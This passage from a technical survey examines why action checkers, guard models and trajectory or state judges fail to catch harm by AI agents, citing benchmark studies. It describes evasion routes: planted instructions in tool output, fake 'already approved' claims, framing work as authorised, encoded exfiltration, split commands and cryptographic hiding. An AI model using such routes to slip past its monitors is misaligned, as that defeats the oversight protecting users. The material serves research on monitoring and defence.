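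Ray proves that no rule or combination of rules that uses the same information can do better than this frontier. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (2025) makes the same point about the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true alarms against its false alarms as its threshold varies. The frontier is the best ROC curve any classifier could have. A better judge can get closer to the frontier with the same information, but going beyond it requires new information.

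Ray also gives a formula for the lowest false-block rate possible for a checker that misses no harmful cases. Such a checker can allow only those harmless cases whose readings harmful cases never produce. In the example these are 9,500 of the 9,900, so the false-block rate is at least 1 − 9,500/9,900, or about 4%. If harmful cases can produce every reading that harmless ones do, the rate is 100%. These calculations assume a fixed population of payments, and the frontier does not account for the possibility that an assistant may propose another payment after the checker blocks one.

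### Adding information

Blackwell proved in 1951 that information source A is at least as useful as source B in every statistical decision problem if and only if someone could produce B by adding noise to A (as stated in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, 2026). Statisticians call this *garbling*, and forgetting a fact is a simple form of it. For example, deleting the payee column from the four-way reading leaves the two-way reading, over or under the cap. A checker can always ignore an extra fact, so finer information never worsens the best achievable trade-off. But it may not improve the trade-off. Knowing whether the amount is an even number of dollars, for instance, would probably add nothing.

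The theorem can also rank facts when neither contains the other, such as whether a payment is over the cap and whether the payee is new. *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures* (2018) gives a test for questions with two answers. One source is at least as good as another exactly when rules using it can achieve every pair of error rates that rules using the other can. By this test, knowing only whether the payee is new is slightly better than knowing only whether the payment is over the cap. A checker that blocks a random 99 in 320 payments to new payees catches 30.3 harmful payments on average, with 99 false blocks. The cap catches 30 with the same number of false blocks.

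Blackwell's theorem then implies that, as a detector of harmful payments, the cap in this example is a noisy version of the new-payee flag. Someone could imitate it by randomly reporting "over" for about 31% of payments to new payees and about one in 9,000 payments to known ones. On average, this would pick out 30 harmful and 99 harmless payments, just as the cap does. Unlike the flag, the cap also limits how much money can leave in a day.

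These results concern the best possible rule, but a real judge may not use the information it is given. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases built from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. Within each pair, the action and the instruction were identical in wording, but the instruction came from the trusted user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge given only the action could do no better than guess. All three of Ray's judges were also given the instruction's source. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion scored 50%, no better than guessing. The pairs are artificial, so the figures show sensitivity to one stated fact and do not predict accuracy in ordinary use.

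### Reading the record and reading the world

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested the theory more directly in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* by varying what a judge could read. The judge was a language model that decided, after an agent had finished, whether the agent had caused harm. The *trajectory judge* read the record of the run, which included the agent's actions and its own account of them. The *state judge* could not read this record but had tools for inspecting the environment the agent had acted in, such as its files. The *combined judge* had both the record and the tools. Within each comparison, the model, the definition of harm and the reasoning effort setting stayed the same.

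The researchers used three environments. The first, OS-Harm, supplied 150 recordings of agents using a computer, with safety labels from human annotators. The other two, a file system and a web browser, came from DecodingTrust-Arena, a collection of tasks for testing whether agents can be led to do harm. Harms in these two included copying private files, recording keystrokes and tampering with stored payment cards, and a separate check determined whether each harm had happened. The table covers the 127 harms that occurred and on which both the trajectory judge and the state judge reached a verdict.

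| Environment | Harms | Caught by both | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The trajectory judge caught 60% of the harms and the state judge 78%. Raising an alarm whenever either did so caught 86%.

The trajectory judge often missed harms that looked like ordinary work in the record. In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, but the trajectory showed only that it had written a card. Setia and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that would fit the email assistant. An agent sends a slide deck to a group, as its user asked, and only the group's membership list shows that one address belongs to an outsider.

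Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught came from OS-Harm. In these eight, the agent complied with an instruction it should have refused but did not change the environment, so the final state contained no evidence of the harm. One of the other two may be a labelling error, because the malicious entries seem to have been in the file before the agent started.

The misses had different causes. In one task the agent deleted a document. The state judge could not detect this, nor could any judge that read only the final state, because that state is the same whether a file was deleted or never existed. But the trajectory judge also missed the harm, even though the trajectory contained the delete command. A miss therefore does not by itself show that the judge lacked the information it needed.

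The extra catches came with more false alarms. On the 86 harmless OS-Harm episodes, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge 14, and the either-judge rule 15. The either-judge rule caught six more harms than the trajectory judge alone but raised nine more false alarms. Because each judge has only one operating point, it is impossible to tell whether the either-judge rule does better than a trajectory judge set to flag more episodes. On the 53 harmless browser episodes, the state judge raised no false alarms but gave no verdict on 26.

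The labels also affect the comparison. Annotators labelled OS-Harm from the trajectories, which favours the trajectory judge. The harms in the other two environments were changes to the world, which favours the state judge. The overall figures of 60% and 78% therefore depend on the mix of environments, and are less reliable than the finding that each judge caught harms the other missed.

#### Fixed checks and changes of route

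DecodingTrust-Arena includes fixed checks that each test for one expected fact, such as a stolen file at a certain location. Setia and colleagues kept the harms the same and changed how the agent carried them out. In the file system, the fixed checks gave the right verdict in 7 of 8 cases on the original route. They failed in all 8 cases with a new destination folder, all 7 with encoded contents, and all 6 with a different mechanism. The state judge was right in all but one of these 21 cases, missing one that used a different mechanism. In total, the fixed checks caught 8 of the 44 file-system harms.

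Unlike the harm in the roofer's case, the stolen file was observable, so a better rule over the same observables would have caught it. The people who wrote the checks had listed too few of the readings in o(H). Setia and colleagues had also chosen the new routes to defeat checks tied to a particular path, name or encoding. They acknowledge that a check comparing the whole monitored system before and after the run would detect a file in an unexpected folder. The simple checks did well on familiar routes. In the browser, they caught all 15 harms that followed the original route but none of the 7 that took a different one. The trajectory judge caught 5 of those 15.

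#### Why one judge with both sources did worse

By Blackwell's theorem, the best rule that uses both sources is at least as good as any rule that uses only one or that combines two separate verdicts. Yet the combined judge caught a smaller share of the harms than the either-judge rule did: 91% against 93% in the file system, 91% against 95% in the browser, and 69% against 77% on OS-Harm. The first two differences amount to an episode or two, so they prove little.

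The combined judge, which also had the trajectory, inspected the environment less than the state judge did. On the same 150 OS-Harm recordings and with the same budget, the state judge made 24.1 tool calls per episode, 18.5 of which gathered evidence, while the combined judge made 12.6, of which 7.4 gathered evidence. Blackwell's theorem compares information that a decision-maker already has, but the combined judge had only the opportunity to collect some of its information. In one browser episode, the state judge and the fixed check both found the harm, but the combined judge reported none.

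The trajectory's wording may also have misled the judge, since whoever writes the prompt can change that wording without changing the harm. In a small experiment, the agent ran the same harmful command with the same result each time, but some prompts described the work as fully authorised. The trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harms without this description and 1 of 6 with it, while the state judge caught all 6 both times. The drop could be chance with so few runs, but the trajectory judge's explanations also suggest that wording misled it. In 27 of its 31 misses in the file system and browser, it cited authorisation, instructions, routine or a similar excuse.

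Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a set of tasks to find routes that existing checks miss, then writing new fixed checks for those routes. They do not recommend it as a live monitor, because it is expensive and its verdicts can vary between runs. A checker in front of `transfer` must decide before the money moves, when there is no sign of the loss yet, so it can only look up facts that already exist, such as the account holder's name. The study was small, with one agent model in each environment and no repeat runs to test whether the verdicts were stable.

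### Whether harm can ever be fully specified

Better observables can narrow the gap, but Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nothing can close it. For a case drawn at random, let O be the true answer to whether it is harmful, and let S be the information in the specification. The *entropy* of O, ent(O), measures the uncertainty in O in bits. The *mutual information*, inf(O; S), measures how much of that uncertainty S removes. Young's theorem states that inf(O; S) < ent(O) whenever O is external to the specification. It would follow that the ratio inf(O; S)/ent(O), which Young calls the safety-capability ratio, is always below 1.

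The payment example gives these quantities a concrete meaning if S is the checker's reading. With 100 harmful payments in 10,000, ent(O) is about 0.081 bits. Reading the cap removes 0.011 bits, for a ratio of 0.13. Reading the cap and whether the payee is new removes 0.049 bits, for a ratio of 0.61. By a standard identity, the remaining gap is

ent(O) − inf(O; S) = ent(O | S),

where ent(O | S) is the uncertainty about harm that is left once S is known. It is zero exactly when S settles the answer in every case that has a positive probability of arising. Young's theorem therefore amounts to the claim that no specification ever settles the answer.

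The first step of the proof sketch assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. It says that O contains information not in S because O is external. The second step says that complete capture would mean S fully determines O, which contradicts the first. But a system can have complete information about a fact that lies outside it. The bank's register of account holders is external to the payment checker, yet an accurate copy would let the checker determine who owns an account. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about the territory. But O is a single yes-or-no answer for each case, and a map that leaves out almost everything can still show correctly whether each river has a bridge.

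Young also appeals to ambiguity, since people mean different things by "harm". Young measures this ambiguity as "semantic entropy" and conjectures that where there is any, no formal system can guarantee alignment. In support, Young argues that because O is uncertain, no specification can contain all the information about O, but this does not follow. A coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and a written record of the result captures the whole bit. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) repeats that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as harm is "necessarily incomplete".

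Either of two further premises could make the conclusion true. One is that the right label for a case depends on whom one asks and the specification does not fix whose answer counts, so a description of the case leaves the label open. In the earlier example of the user's address and the florist, the label stays open until people adopt a definition, which may be a bad one. The other premise is that harmful and harmless cases share a reading with positive probability, as the roofer's payments do. This is the collision condition, which someone has to establish for each harm and each set of observables. *What is Harm?* concedes that others could challenge its assumptions about external reference.

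An incomplete specification can still prevent a harm. The checker that allowed only known payees under the cap had a ratio of 0.61 and blocked all 100 harmful payments. A checker that blocks every payment also prevents every harmful one, even though it uses no information about which payments are harmful. A positive gap means that the checker must sometimes make mistakes, but the designer may be able to limit them to false blocks.

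*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies reward functions, the numerical scores that designers give agents to maximise. It proves a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe reward function must contain. The bound depends on how reliably a well-informed agent could bring about any given outcome. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another. Under that assumption, a designer would have to describe dangers more or less one at a time. But real harms are often related. Someone who knows that it is bad for a thief to take the roofer's deposit also knows that it is bad for a thief to take the rent, so a short description can cover many cases.

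## The same action with and without harm: meaning, authority and alternatives

In the roofer's case, the checker lacked the name of an account's owner, which a bank could supply. Harm also depends on facts that are harder to supply: what a text means to its recipient, who asked for the action, and what would have happened without it. Any of these can differ even when the action is byte-for-byte identical.

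### What a text means to its recipient

Suppose the assistant must not tell strangers that its user has diabetes. It could reveal this by naming the disease, by mentioning her daily insulin, or by saying either in Hungarian. A filter for the word "diabetes" catches only the first, and it also blocks a harmless email about a diabetes charity.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish syntactic from semantic restrictions on a language model's output. A syntactic restriction limits the characters in the text, such as a ban on slurs from a given list, and a program can verify it by searching the text. A semantic restriction limits what the text conveys, such as a ban on instructions for an illegal act. They argue that no filter can reliably enforce semantic restrictions.

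Part of the argument applies Rice's theorem to texts that contain programs. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine from the text of every program whether it has the property. The earlier script that ran another program and then called `transfer` used the same idea. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

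Their other argument applies even to short texts without programs. Suppose the sender and the recipient share a code, a reversible rule that replaces each text with another. If a text is forbidden, its coded version should be forbidden too whenever the recipient can decode it, because the recipient learns the same thing. Suppose the assistant can send only four texts, A, B, C and D, and only A is forbidden. Under a code that swaps A and B, a recipient who gets B learns what A would have told him. Other codes do the same for C and D. A filter with no information about which code the recipient has, if any, must therefore forbid all four. In general, for texts up to any fixed length, the filter must permit either every text or none.

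The collision condition applies here too, because every text can result from some harmful history. An invariant that rules out all of the harm must therefore rule out every text. The filter lacks information about what the recipient knows. Under Rice's theorem, by contrast, the filter has the whole program and still cannot compute the answer.

The argument assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make mistakes at such tasks, though a model with a code interpreter may not. The argument also rules out a text whenever the recipient *might* hold a code that makes it harmful. That standard suits someone who will accept no misses, but it does not depend on how often people use such codes. A judge that reads plain English might still catch most careless leaks.

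Syntactic rules are easy to check, but a text that passes may still convey something forbidden. The strictest version allows only pre-approved texts, which makes the model much less useful. Even then, several permitted texts may combine into a forbidden one.

### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different limit on output filters, using an assumption from cryptography. A *time-lock puzzle* hides a message. Its maker can create the puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a chosen amount of computation to open it, and using many processors at once does not help. The best-known candidate relies on squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Cryptographers believe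 that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, but nobody has proved it. Quantum computers would break this candidate, though newer ones rely on a problem that may be hard even for them.

The theorem also uses a *harmfulness oracle*, a function that assigns each text a harm score, with zero for benign text. The oracle represents how the world would respond. Neither the model nor the filter can query it during use, although both may have learned from examples of its outputs.

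If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any language model M whose outputs are harmless, there is another model M′, about as fast as M, and an oracle that rates the outputs of M′ as harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell those outputs from M's. A filter is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially, so it may be more powerful than the model. In the proof, the harm depends on the contents of a puzzle that would take exponentially long to open. The filter must therefore block both models' outputs at nearly the same rate, so if it stops almost everything from M′, it also stops almost everything from M.

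The theorem shows that some such model and some such oracle exist, but not that any model in use writes such texts or that privacy leaks and fraud have this structure. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They also call the models in their related theorem on prompt filters contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016 an attacker stole over 60 million dollars from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

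The oracle is the least realistic part of the construction. Someone who received such a text by email could not open the puzzle either, unless somebody had given them the primes, in which case the recipient again has a fact that the filter lacks. Without the primes, the harm must come about through a process in the world that no efficient program can anticipate. The paper describes a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients as an example of output that is hard to judge, but a careful auditor might well notice the recommendation.

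Ball and colleagues' theorem on outputs supports the claim that no efficient filter works for every model and every conceivable harm. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorem does not affect a gate that enforces the payment cap, because enforcing the cap never requires deciding whether a text is harmful.

### Who asked for the action

A transfer of 300 dollars to a certain account is proper if the user asked for it and improper if the request came from a stranger's email, even though the arguments of `transfer` are identical in both cases.

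*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) studies agents that harm the people or companies that deploy them. For example, forwarding an email to an outside address is harmful only if the owner doesn't trust that address. The paper lists three things that generic defences lack: which data and credentials belong to the owner, whom the owner trusts with each of them, and which actions the owner has allowed without confirmation. It claims that any classifier without this context will miss some harmful actions. Strictly, such a classifier could avoid missing them by blocking harmless actions as well.

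Zhang and Jiang's experiments give mixed support for blaming missed attacks on missing context. They built a safety gate from fixed rules, a language-model judge and a later check of files and action sequences. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly criminal requests. On AgentDojo, where instructions planted in tool output are meant to redirect an agent, it caught 4 of 27 attacks, and only one of the ten involving financial harm. Some payments had plausible amounts and valid-looking payees, and the gate was not given the user's request. But a general-purpose language model used as a classifier caught similar shares on the two benchmarks, 62.7% and 59.3%. Zhang and Jiang therefore attribute most of their gate's drop to fixed rules written for other tools. They also found that adding the user's goal to the input was not enough, because the defence has to compare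 the goal with the action.

In each of Ray's 123 pairs of identical actions, described earlier, only the source of the instruction differs, so the pairs isolate the question of who asked for the action. He built them from 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 26 attacks.

The 3-billion-parameter judge did little better than guessing. It gave both members the same score in 108 of the 123 pairs, so the source usually made no difference to its scores, and it ranked the other 15 pairs correctly. The 7-billion-parameter judge ranked 116 pairs correctly, tied on six and reversed one.

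The right answers are certain only because Ray stipulates that nobody but the user can grant authority. But real users delegate, and if one says "pay whatever the roofer's invoice comes to", text from an outsider properly sets the amount. An authorised action can also be harmful. The user authorised all four payments to the thief, so a perfect judge of authority would have allowed them.

### Guard models and their internal states

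In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested guard models, language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, on pairs of recorded agent runs. Both runs in a pair had identical messages and the same final action. They differed only in some information missing from the called tool's *schema*, which describes what the tool does and what arguments it takes. The benchmark labels one run in each pair safe and the other unsafe. Jiao and Anderson measured how often a guard gave the unsafe run the higher score, counting ties as half.

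All three guards scored at chance or below. On other pairs, where one run contained openly harmful content, they scored above 0.7.

The researchers then looked inside the models, which represent the text they have read as a long list of numbers at each layer. They subtracted the average list for safe runs from the average for unsafe runs to get a direction, and scored each run by how far it lay along that direction. This simple probe ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly inside the guards and up to 98% inside general-purpose models. It worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the last layer, from which a guard produces its label. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the probe's accuracy fell to near chance, so it was not merely detecting an edited schema.

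The guards therefore received and represented the information that separated the two runs, but their labels did not reflect it. A better readout can fix this kind of failure. Jiao and Anderson trained probes on six benchmarks and raised the average F1, a score that balances misses against false alarms, from 62.3 for the best guard to 80.7 with a simple probe and 86.2 with a refined one. When they kept a whole benchmark out of training, the refined probe scored 65.7 against the guard's 61.1, so much of the gain depended on training data that resembled the test data.

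A probe can't recover a fact that never reached the model. If the thief's email has the same text as the one the roofer would have sent, it produces the same internal states. Separately, a direction in those states might not keep its meaning as the model changes.

### What would have happened otherwise

Many philosophers hold that to harm someone is to leave her worse off than she would have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this *counterfactual comparative account* into a formula. Let a be the action taken, x the context and y the outcome. Let ā be a default action chosen for comparison, and y* the outcome it would have had. U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The harm is

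h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y*. In words, it is the average amount by which she would have been better off under the default, counting only the cases where she would have been better off.

Their medical example shows that two treatments with the same survival rate can differ in the harm they do. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment. The first never kills anyone who would have lived, while the second kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients. Complete survival statistics for both treatments would not reveal this difference.

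In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms a person if her outcome is below the default level and the occurrence of that event instead of some alternative caused her to get that outcome instead of a better one. It *strictly* harms her if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome. The test for causation is to replace the event with the alternative, hold some other facts (possibly none) at their actual values, and check whether the outcome changes.

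#### Two identical cancellations

Suppose the assistant misreads a message and emails a travel agent to cancel the user's flight to her sister's wedding. The travel agent confirms, and she gets a full refund, so only the trip is at stake. Her well-being is 1 if she attends the wedding and 0 if she misses it. The default action is to leave the booking alone, and the default level of well-being is 1.

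In one case, the flight would have left as planned. The harm is 1 − 0 = 1 by Richens and colleagues' formula, and the email strictly harmed her by the other definition. In another case, the airline had already cancelled the flight without telling anyone. Leaving the booking alone would also have led to an outcome of 0, so the harm is 0. The email did not cause her to miss the wedding either, because the flight would not have left whatever the assistant did. The log contains the same email and the same confirmation in both cases.

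A checker that reads only the log can at best estimate the harm. If the airline had secretly cancelled 3% of such flights, the expected harm would be 0.97 in both cases.

The definitions can also disagree. Suppose the assistant cancels the booking on Monday and the airline cancels the flight on Tuesday. The simple formula still gives 0, since she would have missed the wedding anyway. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, and conclude that the heart attack did. Likewise, Tuesday's cancellation did not take the seat from her, because she no longer had one. With that fact held fixed, she would have attended if the assistant had not sent Monday's email, so the email harmed her. Richens and colleagues offer a more complex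 version of their measure that can give the same answer, but the modeller has to choose which causal paths to include.

The earlier condition for covering a harm treats the harm as a set of histories. It still applies here if each history includes enough background facts to determine, with a causal model, what would have happened otherwise. The checker's reading must then distinguish cases that may differ only in an event that never took place.

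#### Choosing the comparison

Whether an action counts as harm can depend on which alternative it is compared with, and someone has to choose that alternative. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash into a stopped car, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered clear. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. The assistant's user could likewise say that the assistant should have asked her before cancelling anything.

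Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparing options in pairs can produce a circular ranking. In their example with three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a circular ranking. But expected utility gives the same score to the two treatments with 80% survival, which the counterfactual measure was meant to avoid.

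Richens and colleagues prove a related result about scoring rules that use only the context, the action and the outcome. For any such rule, under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the rule favour an action over an alternative that does less expected harm and is at least as good for the person. The result is about the objectives agents pursue, not about checkers, but it shows that adding outcomes to a record does not remove the need for a causal model.

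A checker could instead rely on the agent's own view of the harm, but that view can generally be inferred from behaviour only to within a range. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives the tightest bounds that behavioural data allow on how much harm an AI system believes its decisions cause.

### Harm by doing nothing

Suppose a home insurance premium falls due and the assistant makes no payment. One user had asked the assistant to pay it, and her cover lapses just before a flood. Another user had already paid by card and loses nothing. A checker that reads only proposed actions has no action to check in either case.

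Beckers and colleagues allow the absence of an action to be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. They use a default level of well-being to separate harm from a mere failure to benefit. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. An assistant that pays the exact restaurant bill would leave the same record in both places. If harm were instead measured against a default action, the verdict would depend on which action was chosen as the default. If the default were to do nothing, then doing nothing could never count as harm, even for the user whose cover lapsed.

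*OMIT the Action* (2026) uses a similar contrast to test language models for a bias towards inaction. It contains 218 pairs of moral scenarios in which doing nothing has opposite results. In one pair, a deer lives if the agent does nothing in the first scenario, but in the second a friend will euthanise the deer unless someone intervenes. A model counts as biased if it recommends inaction in both scenarios.

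A gate that only allows or blocks actions can't make a missing payment, even if a rule with a deadline lets it detect the omission. It can also cause the harm itself. If the premium is 600 dollars, the payment cap blocks it and the cover lapses, which may cost the user more than anything else that year. Ray's theorem leaves out this cost because it treats a blocked action as having no outside effect, a reasonable simplification for proving what a gate can enforce.

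### Putting the missing facts on record

A developer can turn much of this context into fields that a simple checker can read. The user can approve a payment, the assistant can declare its purpose, and the software can track where each piece of data came from (its *provenance*). In Ray's pairs, if a trustworthy field named the source of the instruction, a one-line rule could separate every authorised call from its unauthorised twin without a judge. This is a large gain, but someone must then make sure the fields are true and mean what the rule assumes.

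An approval shows only that somebody pressed a button. To treat it as the user's consent, the developer must trust the login system and assume that the screen showed the payment that would go out. Even then, an approval is good evidence of what the user wanted but, as with the roofer's client, poor evidence of who owns the account.

A declared purpose is only as reliable as whoever writes it. If the assistant writes "deposit for roof repairs", anyone who has misled the assistant can influence that text. Ray tested how judges react to such claims by adding a short statement to 35 attackers' instructions, saying that an administrator had already approved the request. With the correct labels unchanged and a fixed threshold, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A checker that reads approvals from a protected database would not be affected by that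 statement, but the developer must then control who can write to the database.

Provenance tracking could label the roofer's account number as coming from an email rather than from the user. The developer must trust the software to keep that label attached when the assistant copies or summarises the message. Even a correct label does not show whether the number is right. Honest roofers also send their account numbers by email, so a rule that blocks every account number from an email would block theirs too.

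To limit what a message can mean, the developer can replace free text with a form that has a few permitted values, such as "delivery on Thursday". This removes most of the room for hidden content if the recipient reads the form in the ordinary way. But a recipient who has agreed on a code with the sender can still read a message in the choice between Thursday and Friday.

The hardest of these facts to record is what would have happened if the assistant had not acted, because it did not happen. Before the assistant cancels the wedding flight, the checker could look up the flight's status with the airline and store the result. But if the status is "scheduled", someone still has to assume that the airline's system is up to date and that a flight listed as scheduled on Monday would have left on Friday.

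## Harm that no single action shows

Some harms result from a combination of actions that the rules permit individually. Suppose the assistant can also open the user's files. It is allowed to read her medical letters so that it can help with her appointments, and to email the roofer so that he knows when to come. If it reads a letter and then emails him, the email could reveal her diagnosis. A checker that considers each action separately would allow both.

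### Giving the checker a memory

A checker can stop this sequence with one bit of memory. It sets the bit to 1 when the assistant opens a confidential file, and from then on it blocks every email to a recipient who is not on the approved list. This rule is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, but it also blocks many harmless emails. For example, after reading one confidential letter, the assistant can't email a roofer who isn't on the list to confirm a Thursday appointment.

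A checker that records which data went into which text can be more selective. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then tries to send to the auditor. The rules permit the tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name.

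The monitor stores a graph of files and what the agent did with them. When the agent writes a new file, the graph links it to all its inputs and, through them, to their sources. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares the expected result with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown". Hossain and colleagues tested it on 80 violations that only earlier steps could reveal, and removed one component at a time.

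| Version of the monitor | Violations caught, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| No links between files | 48 | 6 |
| No stored state | 16 | 3 |
| No access to the user's restriction | 30 | 15 |
| Complete, but some events missing from the record | 51 | 8 |

Memory made the largest difference, but the user's restriction also mattered, because without it the monitor could only warn about sensitive actions in general. The 80 cases are five scripted variants of each of 16 templates, so they are less varied than 80 unrelated cases would be.

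People also find these sequences hard to spot. In the same paper, 80 volunteers decided whether to approve an agent's proposed actions. They approved 55% of the unsafe ones when they saw an ordinary prompt, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's restriction and a full log. They approved 24.2% when they saw the same facts arranged to show the combined consequence, though the drop from 32.5% could be chance.

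Some of these harms can be caught with just a running total, as with the payment cap. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran the language model Qwen3-30B as a calendar assistant whose user had agreed to a limited amount of disclosure. In 22 of 60 runs, the assistant's total disclosure exceeded the limit, although each action passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose still allowed 20 failures in 60 runs, no measurable improvement. A guard that added up the disclosures allowed no failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

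### SafetyDrift

A checker that stops only the last step may leave a task half done. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, tried to predict violations several steps ahead. They define *safety drift* as a sequence of actions that each appear safe in their immediate context but together violate a safety property.

Their monitor records the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These have five, four and three possible values, giving 60 states. Twelve fixed rules assign each state to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has accessed sensitive data and used the network irreversibly is rated "violated" and remains at that level.

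Dhodapkar and Pishori then treated the levels as a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. They estimated these chances from 285 recorded runs. An agent at "mild" had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to "elevated" and a 13% chance of moving to "violated". An agent at "elevated" had a 7% chance of moving to "violated". The chance of going from "mild" to "violated" within two steps is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%. The monitor makes this calculation five steps ahead, with separate estimates for each kind of task, and intervenes when the chance exceeds a threshold.

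The full data came from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks.

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs that reached "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |

On 72 runs not used for estimation, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps early, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. When it could read the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9% and raised false alarms on 47.1%.

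Much of the monitor's advantage may come from information about the type of task. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without reading any actions, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). These rates are almost the same as the monitor's, so the experiment is weak evidence that tracking the sequence helped.

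The violations are also labels that the twelve rules assigned to traces. The labelling program usually recorded only that the agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that it could not detect whether the agent had removed the sensitive parts first, so some of the 186 violations may have leaked nothing. The same limitation applies to their finding that every agent eventually reaches "violated" if it keeps running. The fitted model gives this result because every level has some chance of leading to "violated" and no state represents a finished task.

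### Combinations nobody wrote down

A checker's memory is useful only if a rule connects the facts in it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) presents 600 computer tasks in which the instruction and every screen are harmless on their own but dangerous in combination. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and has medical advice to avoid water above 38 °C. A checker could store both facts and still allow the booking, unless somebody had written a rule to compare them. The tasks involve 150 such comparisons, including drug interactions, allergies and expired consent.

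Agents often failed to make the comparison themselves. Ten configurations of general-purpose models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Their rates fell to between 1.1% and 22% when the user stated the danger in one sentence. Five configurations of Claude and GPT models completed it in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of them finished only 24% to 66% of the matching harmless tasks.

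An attacker can also split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to write one function that returns half of a file-deletion command and another that returns the rest. The user then asks the agent to join and run the results. The paper's defence is a trained component that summarises the whole conversation and steers the model before each action. It kept the attack success rate below 8% on two benchmarks, but it estimates danger from learned patterns rather than enforcing a stated rule.

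### Rules about more than one run

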